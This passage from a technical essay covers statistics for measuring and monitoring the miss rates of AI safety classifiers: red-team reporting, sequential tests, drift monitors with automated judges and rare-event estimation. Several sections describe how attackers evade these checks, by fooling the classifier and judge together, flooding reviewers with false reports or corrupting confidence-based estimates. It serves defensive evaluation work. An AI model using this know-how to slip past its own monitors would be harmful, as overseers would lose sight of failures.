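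Operators should therefore publish the class rates with their intervals, along with the average under a few stated scenarios. Readers who expect a different mix can then calculate their own average. The scenario shares are guesses, and the class rates can also change as attackers improve. Even if the mix is exactly right, the 31% has a margin of about 5 points from sampling error. The table has no row for attacks that nobody has seen yet, but a cautious operator can add one with an assumed miss rate of 100%. Every 1% of prohibited traffic that moves into that row then adds about 0.9 points to the example day's average.

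The worst-case rate is the highest miss rate of any possible attack. It is 100% if a single attack always gets through. The 90% in the table is an estimate for one broad class, which may include attacks that always work, and better attacks may exist that nobody sent that day. Sampling can put a lower bound on the worst-case rate but not an upper bound, because the sample contains only attacks that somebody has already thought of. When one success is enough to cause serious harm, the useful measurement is how much effort it takes to find an attack that works, not the average miss rate.

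### Effort and stopping rules in red-teaming

Red-team results show how much effort the attackers made only if the report states it. Suppose each attempt against a classifier has an independent 1% chance of success. A team that makes ten attempts has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once. With 100 attempts the chance is 63%, and with 1,000 it is almost 100%. Published "attack success rates" for the same classifier can differ this much because one team made more attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues would call comparing such rates an apples-to-oranges comparison.

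The reported success rate also depends on when attackers stop. Suppose many teams attack this classifier, and each stops at its first success and reports one success divided by its number of attempts. The reported rates will average 4.7%, nearly five times the true rate, because teams that succeed early by luck report very high rates. A team that succeeds on its second attempt, for example, reports 50%. If every team instead gives up after 100 failed attempts, 37% of them will report no successes.

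A red-team report should therefore include at least the following:

| What to report | Why the result depends on it |
|---|---|
| Hours, and the number of people | Experts who study replies for a week may find what a quick test does not |
| Attempts, and how many separate campaigns they belong to | More attempts give more chances of success, but related attempts are not independent |
| Incentives | A bounty for any success attracts different work from a bounty for the most serious one |
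| Access | People who see scores, know the policy or pay nothing per attempt have an advantage |
| Stopping rule | Stopping at the first success biases the simple rate upwards |

The red-team exercise mentioned earlier found one vulnerability in 198,000 queries. Those queries could have come from programs running overnight or from months of expert work, and the result would be very different evidence about the classifier in each case.

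### Checking the same rate repeatedly

Operators also have to notice when a rate changes, so they test it again as new labels arrive. Each test is another opportunity for a false alarm. In cancer research, Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, calculated how quickly the risk grows when researchers repeat a test at the 5% level on accumulating data:

| Number of tests | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 100 | 1,000 |
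|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one false alarm | 5% | 8% | 14% | 19% | 25% | 37% | 53% |

An operator who runs such a test after each of ten equal batches therefore has a 19% chance of announcing a change when nothing has changed, and that chance approaches 100% as the number of tests grows. Ten independent tests would give a 40% chance, but here each test reuses all the earlier data, so successive results tend to agree.

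In Pocock's survey of 40 research teams, 33 analysed results while their trial was still running, and 22 of the 38 who answered a question about stopping rules had none. Pocock's remedy is to use a stricter significance level for each test. For ten tests, a level of 1.06% brings the overall risk of a false positive back to 5%. In one lymphoma trial with five planned analyses, the final comparison of two treatments was significant at the 5% level but not at the required 1.58%, so Pocock called the result interesting but inconclusive.

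This works when researchers know in advance how many times they will look at the data. People who monitor a classifier usually don't know, because they keep monitoring it for as long as the service runs.

### Intervals that stay valid at every look

A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, that all contain the true rate together with a stated probability. The operator can check it after every label and stop at any time. Ding, Gandy and Hahn (2016), in *A simple method for implementing Monte Carlo tests*, use a version that the statistician Herbert Robbins published in 1970. After *n* requests with *k* failures, the interval consists of every rate *p* for which

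(*n* + 1) × C(*n*, *k*) × *p*<sup>*k*</sup>(1 − *p*)<sup>*n* − *k*</sup> > ε.

Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* requests out of *n*, and ε is the permitted chance of error, such as 0.05. The terms after *n* + 1 give the binomial probability of *k* failures.

The formula compares the probability of the observed count of failures if the failure rate is *p* with its probability if every rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely. In the second case, each possible count has probability 1/(*n* + 1). The interval drops *p* once this probability is at least 20 times the probability under *p*. If *p* is the true rate, the ratio of the second probability to the first starts at 1, and its expected value stays at 1 however long the monitoring lasts. A standard inequality then implies that the ratio has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20.

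The cost of this protection is a wider interval. For a sample of 3,000 requests:

| Failures | Exact interval for a single look | Confidence sequence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 0.12% | 0 to 0.37% |
| 5 | 0.05% to 0.39% | 0.01% to 0.72% |

Suppose a vendor promises a false positive rate of at most 0.1%, and a customer has checked 10,000 legitimate requests. It would take 18 wrongful blocks to put the whole exact interval above the promised rate with a single planned test, or 27 with the confidence sequence.

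Robbins's version is wider than it needs to be. When Ding and colleagues allowed a 0.1% chance of error and tested against a rate of 5%, the actual chance of error over 50,000 trials was only about half the allowed 0.1%, and it was lower still for rarer events. *Inference with Sequential Monte-Carlo Computation of p-values* (2024) uses the same formula for an upper limit but notes that statisticians have since developed narrower sequences.

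The formula also requires requests to be independent and have the same fixed failure rate. Ding and colleagues designed their method for repeated draws in a computer simulation, which reasonably meet these requirements, but attackers change the failure rate.

### Monitoring a rate that moves

Podkopaev and Ramdas avoid the assumption of a fixed rate by monitoring the running average, which is the mean of the failure rates in all periods since monitoring began. Before deployment, the operator labels a baseline sample and computes an upper limit for the normal failure rate. Afterwards, the operator updates a lower limit for the running average with each new batch of labels. The system raises an alarm when

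lower limit for the running average > upper limit for the baseline + tolerance.

The tolerance is the increase the operator will accept. The lower limit comes from a confidence sequence that allows the rate to vary, so the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays within a chosen level. The labels can also arrive late and in batches, as human labels usually do.

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, add a judge to this scheme. In each round, the judge labels many cases and people label a few, and prediction-powered inference combines both sets of labels into an unbiased estimate for the round. The operator can change the judge's weight over time, but must calculate it only from earlier rounds to keep the estimate unbiased.

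In their simulations, each step supplied one true label and 15 machine labels, and the model under test gradually or suddenly faced harder cases:

| Task | Running average passes the limit | Alarm with a judge | Alarm with true labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying images | Step 600 | About step 760 | About step 800 |
| Answering questions | Step 280 | About step 500 | About step 530 |

The judge shortened the delay by about 20% in the image test and 12% in the question-answering test. Better judges helped more, with the average alarm in the question-answering test coming at step 509 with the weakest of five judges and step 450 with the strongest. These tests allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, and an operator who wanted 5% would have to wait longer for an alarm.

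The false-alarm guarantee requires at least one human label in every round, independent draws within each round (a random sample from a large log is close enough), and a score with fixed limits, such as 0 for a correct verdict and 1 for a failure. It doesn't depend on the judge's accuracy, so an attacker who fools the judge can delay an alarm but can't make false alarms more frequent than the guarantee allows. The method doesn't guarantee that the monitor will detect a real change quickly.

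*Scientific Validity of PPI Mean Monitoring*, from the Python library GLIDE, simulates 250 streams of 100 batches each, with a constant failure rate of 30%, below the alarm limit of 35%. Testing every batch separately exceeded the false-alarm budget of 20% before the end, while the monitor's false-alarm rate stayed near zero. When the failure rate did jump, the monitor detected it sooner and more often with a judge than without one. The 30% rate makes this much easier than the running example. At a rate of 0.1%, the 4,000 human labels in each stream would include only about four failures.

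Monitoring a running average can also be slow, because old results count as much as new ones. GLIDE's *Monitoring a deployed system for drift* simulates a failure rate that starts to climb after week 15. The tutorial's settings imply that the weekly rate passes the 30% limit in week 18 and the running average passes it in week 25. The alarm comes in week 38, when the weekly rate is already about 55%. A longer history lengthens the delay. If a classifier's miss rate jumps from 10% to 70% after a year, the running average takes 34 days to pass 15%, even with perfect labels.

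An operator can shorten the memory by regularly starting a new monitor. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe a version that starts one at every point in time and raises an alarm as soon as any monitor does. Such a system will eventually raise a false alarm, so the operator has to choose an acceptable average time between false alarms rather than a total risk of one.

### Estimating errors without labels

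Some monitoring software estimates accuracy from the classifier's own confidence instead of human labels. *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring* (Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues, 2025) analyses the simplest such method, which estimates accuracy as the average confidence. If a classifier gives 1,000 verdicts with an average confidence of 99%, the method predicts ten errors. Two of the researchers work at NannyML, a company whose monitoring library uses a closely related method.

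Kivimäki and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased if the confidence scores are calibrated, meaning that verdicts with 99% confidence are right 99% of the time. The scores must be calibrated on current traffic, not just on data from before deployment. They can plausibly stay calibrated if only the mix of inputs changes, for example because more users send borderline messages and the classifier is correctly less sure about them. They lose calibration under concept shift, where the right verdict for a given input changes, as it might when a harmless phrase becomes a coded threat.

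Kivimäki and colleagues ran experiments on artificial data in which the mix of inputs changed but the right answers did not. In the harder of two settings, the accuracy of a simple model fell from 80% to 52%, and the estimate was off by 27 percentage points on average, even though they had calibrated the model beforehand. For the best models, the error stayed near one point. The estimate's error correlated almost perfectly with the calibration error (0.98 and 0.99 in the two settings), so the method is about as good as the calibration. They advise using such estimates only where concept shift, a change in the right answers themselves, is unlikely, and warn that there is no reliable way to recognise it without true labels.

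A successful attacker breaks the calibration by getting the classifier to give low scores to prohibited requests. Take the earlier example in which 1,000 additional prohibited requests get through. If the classifier gives each a 0.1% chance of being prohibited, the method counts them as one expected miss, and the lower the attack pushes the scores, the smaller that count becomes. If the method's estimate of the miss rate was accurate before the attack, it rises only from 10% to 10.2%, while the true rate rises from 10% to 70%.

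The method is safer for measuring false positives, because legitimate users rarely try to make their traffic look prohibited. An operator could use it to notice when the classifier becomes less certain about ordinary traffic, and then ask people to label a sample.

### Requests that also fool the judge

A judge reads the same text as the classifier, so an attack on one may work on the other. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) found that changing the style of a model's answers could raise a safety judge's false negative rate, the share of harmful answers it labels safe, by up to 24 percentage points. When answers were altered to deceive the judge, some judges labeled every harmful one safe.

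In the running example, suppose the 1,000 additional prohibited requests fool both the classifier and the judge. Among the requests the classifier allowed, the judge flags the same 1,042 as before the attack. The Rogan-Gladen correction, using the judge's old error rates, then gives about 50 misses when there are 1,050. People who read every request the judge flagged would not find the additional 1,000 either.

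Judges can also err in the other direction and count failed attacks as successes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four safety judges with human labels on answers that four language models gave under attack. On a set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, the judges were on average only slightly more accurate than guessing. The set was unusually hard, however, because the researchers had people label only answers that another judge had flagged as harmful. This excluded plain refusals, which are easy to classify. It also excluded every harmful answer that the other judge had missed, so the study can't measure how often that happens.

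By the paper's counts, people considered 1,437 of the 6,642 selected answers harmful, which is 22%, but the text gives the figure as 78%. The paper appears to have swapped the two percentages, since it also states that the least harmful ratings were the most common.

False successes accumulate over repeated attempts. If a judge wrongly reports success on 1% of failed attempts, an attacker who makes 100 failed attempts at one question has a 63% chance of at least one reported success. Some tests in the study made up to 10,000 attempts per question. *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several reported successes for each question and multiplying the reported success rate by the judge's precision. Precision varies between attacks, so it has to be measured using human labels on the same kind of attack.

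### Floods of reports and samples that attackers cannot steer

Attackers can also hide real misses from reviewers by flooding them with false reports. Suppose users normally send 200 reports a day about content that the classifier allowed, 20 of which describe real misses, and reviewers have time to read 1,000. An attacker then submits 19,800 false reports. Reviewers who pick 1,000 of the 20,000 at random will find one real miss on average instead of 20. The share of reports they uphold falls from 10% to 0.1%, so the classifier seems to have improved. Ranking reports by a risk score helps only if the attacker can't produce false reports that get high scores.

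Reserving some of the reviewers' time for a random sample of all requests protects against this. The system should choose the sample with random numbers that outsiders can't predict, and without regard to the classifier's score, the judge's label or any user report. Attackers then can't make a particular request less likely to be read. They also shouldn't be able to find out which requests are in the sample, because they could behave differently when they know they are being watched.

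Such a sample can be fairly small if the attack is large. Suppose people label 200 randomly chosen allowed requests every day, or 2,800 over two weeks. If 1,050 prohibited requests get through each day during an attack, the labels would include about three misses on average, with a 95% chance of at least one. If only the usual 50 get through, the average would be 0.14. One miss would be only weak evidence of an attack, because there is a 13% chance of finding at least one in ordinary traffic, but the chance of finding three or more there is less than 1 in 2,000. These calculations assume that reviewers recognise every miss. The operator should set the alarm rule before looking at the labels.

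Attackers can still dilute a random sample by sending many harmless requests. If traffic grows tenfold, only 20 of the 200 daily labels fall on the original traffic. The operator can limit this by choosing random accounts and then a few requests from each, although an attacker with thousands of accounts could dilute that sample too. An unexplained rise in traffic or new accounts is therefore a reason to label more requests until its source is clear.

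## Failure rates too small to observe directly

By the rule of three, showing that a classifier fails on fewer than one request in a million takes about three million random requests without a failure. If the classifier fails once, it takes about 4.7 million. Every request must also be labeled correctly, and at thirty seconds each, labeling three million takes 25,000 hours. An automated judge with a false alarm rate of 0.1% would be much faster, but it would wrongly flag about 3,000 requests and could still miss real failures.

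A miss rate this low is even harder to show, because only prohibited requests count toward the three million. The classifier in the running example receives 500 prohibited requests a day, so collecting three million would take 16 years.

### What testing alone can establish

Engineers met this problem in aircraft software, which is typically required to have a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight. In 1993, Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that no feasible amount of testing can show that a program meets this requirement. They assume that the tester only feeds in inputs and checks outputs, that the test inputs resemble those in real use, and that each input has the same small chance of causing a failure. The requirement then means an average of one failure in ten billion hours, so waiting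 for a single failure would take 1.1 million years with one copy of the program and 114 years with 10,000 copies. If the chance of failure changes over time, testing takes even longer.

Butler and Finelli also reject the shortcut of extrapolating from the progress made by fixing bugs. In one program, the failure rate per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the requirement, and the last of them would take about 340,000 years to find.

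The other shortcut is to run several independently written programs and take a majority vote of their outputs. If each of three programs fails once in 10,000 hours and their failures are independent, two will fail together about three times in 100 million hours. But if programmers tend to make the same mistakes, the true figure might be once in 100,000 hours, over 300 times as often. A year of testing would probably not reveal the difference, because even at the higher rate there is a 92% chance of seeing no joint failure. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of a program failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

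Operators can make the same error with chained classifiers. If two classifiers each miss one prohibited request in 1,000, an operator who assumes their misses are independent will conclude that only one in a million gets past both. But requests that get past one classifier often get past another, so the true rate is probably higher. Testing whether it is really as low as one in a million would again take millions of prohibited requests.

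Littlewood and Strigini similarly concluded in 1993 that a run of requests without a failure supports a confident forecast only for a much shorter run. Suppose a tester initially considers every failure rate equally likely and then sees *n* requests without a failure. The chance of no failures in the next *n* requests is (*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 1), or about 50%. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood calls the levels of reliability that can be claimed with scientific justification "relatively modest".

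Developers know how they designed the system, and this knowledge can greatly reduce the testing needed. Suppose an operator is 90% sure that a classifier practically never fails, but thinks there is a 10% chance that it has a flaw that makes it fail three times in a million requests. About 250,000 requests without a failure would make the operator 95% sure that there is no such flaw.

But most of that 95% was there before the test, and the operator has to justify it. A record of similar designs would help only if somebody had shown that those designs fail this rarely, which would have taken millions of clean requests for each. Butler and Finelli make the same point about models of joint failure, which would need even more testing to validate than a single program. Littlewood and Strigini accept that combining several kinds of evidence raises the level of reliability that engineers can justify,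 but not by enough for the most demanding requirements. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software, while acknowledging that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

Butler and Finelli's 1993 argument only partly applies to classifiers. A classifier that judges a million requests a day and fails on one in a million fails about once a day, which they would class as low reliability. At 100 requests a second, it could process three million test requests in about eight hours. The obstacles are obtaining labels and prohibited requests, rather than machine time. Attackers also violate the assumption that test inputs resemble the inputs the classifier receives in use.

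### A failure probability for one input

A classifier built on a language model may give different verdicts on the same input, whereas one that compares a calculated score with a threshold normally gives the same verdict every time. The language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and many systems choose a token at random according to those probabilities. If the model writes out its reasoning before the verdict, one different word early on can lead to a different conclusion. Each prohibited request can therefore have its own probability of getting through, and the miss rate for traffic is the average of these probabilities.

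Classifiers with the same average miss rate can pose very different risks. A miss rate of 0.1% might mean that one prohibited request in 1,000 always gets through, or that every prohibited request gets through once in 1,000 attempts. In the second case, anyone who keeps sending the same request will eventually succeed. Distinguishing the two cases requires testing the same requests repeatedly, because the average can be the same in both when each request is tested only once.

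Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measured this kind of probability for language models' answers to harmful questions. The models usually refused many of these questions but had a small chance of giving each one a harmful answer. Across many questions, the chance of at least one harmful answer could be high even when no single question was likely to produce one.

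Estimating a probability of one in 100,000 to within 50% by repeating the request takes about 1.6 million runs. Simulation methods are designed to reach the same precision with fewer runs.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes failures more common in the sample, then weights the outputs to correct the estimated failure rate. The weights work like those for real traffic, but here the analyst changes the model that generates the outputs instead of choosing which existing requests to label.

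1. Build an altered model that fails more often, for example by shifting the original model's internal activations.
2. Generate *n* outputs from the altered model and mark the failures.
3. Give each output *x* the weight *P*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*), where *P* is its probability under the original model and *Q* its probability under the altered one.
4. Add up the weights of the failures and divide by *n*.

As with real traffic, the sampling probabilities cancel, so the estimate is right on average. Suppose the original model fails once in 100,000 runs and the altered model fails once in ten. A thousand runs of the altered model then produce about 100 failures with an average weight of 1/10,000, which gives an estimate of one in 100,000. Direct sampling would need about ten million runs to produce as many failures.

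This works only if the altered model can produce every kind of failure that the original can, and does so often enough. Otherwise the estimate is usually too low, as in the insecure-code experiments by Reichherzer and colleagues.

### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting divides a rare event into a series of less rare ones. It needs a score that shows how close each case is to failure. If *L*₁ < *L*₂ < … < *L<sub>K</sub>* are levels of that score and *L<sub>K</sub>* is failure itself, then

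P(failure) = P(score ≥ *L*₁) × P(score ≥ *L*₂ | score ≥ *L*₁) × … × P(score ≥ *L<sub>K</sub>* | score ≥ *L<sub>K−1</sub>*).

The analyst draws 1,000 cases, sets the first level at the score that the top 10% reach, and discards the rest. The analyst then copies the survivors to get back to 1,000 cases and changes the copies at random, rejecting any change that takes a case below the level. The analyst repeats these steps, raising the level each time, until it reaches the score that counts as failure. If this takes six rounds and 10% of the cases survive each one, the estimated failure rate is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. In the ideal case, where the random changes make the copies independent, the standard error is about 23% of the estimate.

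Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, used splitting to estimate how often a random sequence of tokens makes a language model rank one particular token as the most likely to come next. Only the input is random, since the model always gives the same output for the same sequence. They tested three small models, with one, two and four layers. The true probabilities ranged from one in a billion to one in 100,000, according to reference runs with 4.3 billion samples. At the low end, a reference figure is based on only about four occurrences of the event, so its standard error is 48%.

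Their splitting method varies the model's internal activations instead of the text because activations, unlike words, can change gradually. They compared it with importance sampling over texts and with quadratic logit decomposition, which divides activations into two parts and recombines parts from different inputs. Importance sampling often found no text that triggered the rarest events, so its estimate was zero. Quadratic logit decomposition avoided zeros but tended to overestimate probabilities, especially for the rarest events. The splitting method was less biased, but its errors varied more from token to token.

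Those errors were large. For splitting and recombination, their standard deviation across tokens ranged from 0.6 to 3.1 powers of ten, or from a factor of four to more than 1,000. When Parulekar and Liu penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, splitting did better than recombination on two of the three models and about equally well on the third. Recombination did better when they penalised underestimates heavily, as a safety team might. They say that splitting does not certify a model, partly because some of the activations it reaches may not correspond to any real text.

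### Weighted ensembles

A weighted ensemble uses the original model throughout but spends more runs on outputs that look likely to fail. Physicists developed the method for simulating molecules, and Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, brought it to language models in October 2026. It estimates how often a model fails on one fixed prompt:

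1. Start *N* answers, each with a weight of 1/*N*, and let the model write a few tokens of each.
2. Sort the partial answers into groups with similar prospects of ending in failure.
3. Give each group the same number of places, and fill them by drawing answers from the group at random in proportion to their weights. Promising answers end up with several copies, while many others disappear.
4. Divide each group's total weight equally among its new members.
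5. Let the model continue, repeat the sorting at intervals, and finally add up the weights of the completed answers that are failures.

Suppose 10 of 1,000 partial answers look promising. After one round, the promising group and the rest have 500 members each. The promising group has a total weight of 0.01, so each member weighs 0.01/500, or 0.00002, and five failures among them contribute 0.0001 to the estimate. The smallest nonzero estimate from directly sampling 1,000 answers is 0.001.

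The estimate is unbiased no matter how the analyst groups the answers, because redistributing them preserves each group's weight. A poor grouping only increases the variance. Liu and colleagues mostly grouped early partial answers by the model's internal activations and later ones by a harmfulness score.

The tests covered toxic stories from TinyStories-33M, a very small model, and harmful answers from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The table shows how far the average estimate was from the reference rate for one story prompt and three kinds of request to Llama. The importance-sampling column covers two methods, Twisted SMC and LMTailRisk.

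| Task | Reference rate | Error, weighted ensemble | Error, importance sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic story | 0.00124% | 1% to 4% (best three versions) | 10% and 35% |
| Disinformation | 2.59% | 14% | 54% and 31% |
| Hate and harassment | 3.79% | 16% | 79% and 44% |
| Illegal goods | 0.25% | 26% | 100% and 129% |

The small errors in the first row are partly luck. The reference rate comes from about 13 toxic stories in 1,048,576, so its 95% interval runs from 0.0007% to 0.0021%. Each estimate averages 40 runs of 14,336 samples, and the runs varied widely. Even the version with the least variation had an average of 0.00129% and a standard deviation between runs of 0.0020%, so the standard error of its average is about a quarter of the average itself.

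To reach the same variance, this version needed just under half as many samples as direct sampling. Grouping by the harmfulness score alone needed more than twice as many. The clearer benefit was that only 3% of the best version's runs returned zero, compared with about 84% of direct sampling runs of the same size.

On Llama, the method's spread between runs for illegal goods was less than half that of direct sampling, but for the two more common behaviours it was no smaller. These comparisons are rough, with only five runs each, but they suggest that the method is worth its complexity only when failures are rare.

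The method also lets an analyst change the definition of failure afterwards. Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold for another story prompt, which made the event more than six times as common. The importance-sampling estimates were then about 60% too low, while estimates from weighted ensembles that used internal activations were off by no more than about 2%. An operator whose policy becomes stricter could rescore old outputs in the same way.

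### From model outputs to verdicts

Both 2026 papers study what language models write, and neither tests a classifier that allows or blocks requests, so applying their methods to classifiers is an inference. It is most plausible for a classifier that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, because a weighted ensemble could copy the partial reasoning that seems likely to end in the wrong verdict. If the classifier chooses a single "allow" or "block" token, the analyst can read that token's probability directly from the model, without simulation.

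Simulating traffic is harder. Parulekar and Liu could recognise their rare event from the model's output alone, but an output counts as a miss only if the request was prohibited. The analyst therefore needs a reliable label for every simulated request or a generator that produces only prohibited ones. Even then, the simulation estimates the miss rate for the generator's requests, which may not resemble the ones attackers send.

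### Extrapolating from the highest risks

Jones and colleagues take another approach, which is to measure the failure probability of each query in a small test and predict how high the largest will be among many more queries. They convert each probability *p* into a score, *ψ* = −ln(−ln *p*), which rises with *p*. They then assume that among the riskiest queries,

ln(share of queries with a score above *ψ*) = *aψ* + *b*,

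where *a* and *b* are constants fitted to the ten highest scores. Extreme-value theory, the mathematics of maximums, gives some reason to expect this straight line, but does not guarantee it.

On this assumption, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −ln *p* for the riskiest query by the same factor. Suppose −ln *p* is 16 for the riskiest query in 100 and 12 for the riskiest in 1,000, a factor of 0.75. The forecast is then 9 for the riskiest in 10,000 and 6.75 for the riskiest in 100,000. The last figure corresponds to a failure probability of 0.12%, compared with about six in a million for the riskiest query in the test of 1,000.

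Jones and colleagues tested such forecasts on questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances, using several Claude models from 2024. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 questions to predict the highest probability of one specific harmful answer to any question in a set of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of 50, so the 28% of forecasts that missed by more than a factor of ten must have been wrong by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. In a smaller test, where any answer containing a key term counted, the average error was only 0.17 powers of ten, or a factor of about 1.5.

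These tests drew the small and large sets from the same source, and the simulated attackers did not adapt. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a small set may not capture the extreme tail. In the example above, suppose one query in 20,000 belongs to a separate kind that always causes a failure. There is a 95% chance that the test of 1,000 contains none. The ten highest scores then all come from ordinary queries and may fit the line perfectly. The forecast for the riskiest query in 100,000 is still 0.12%, but about five of the 100,000 will fail every time. Without further assumptions, a test of 1,000 queries with no such failures can rule out a separate kind only if it makes up more than about 0.3% of all queries, or 300 in 100,000.
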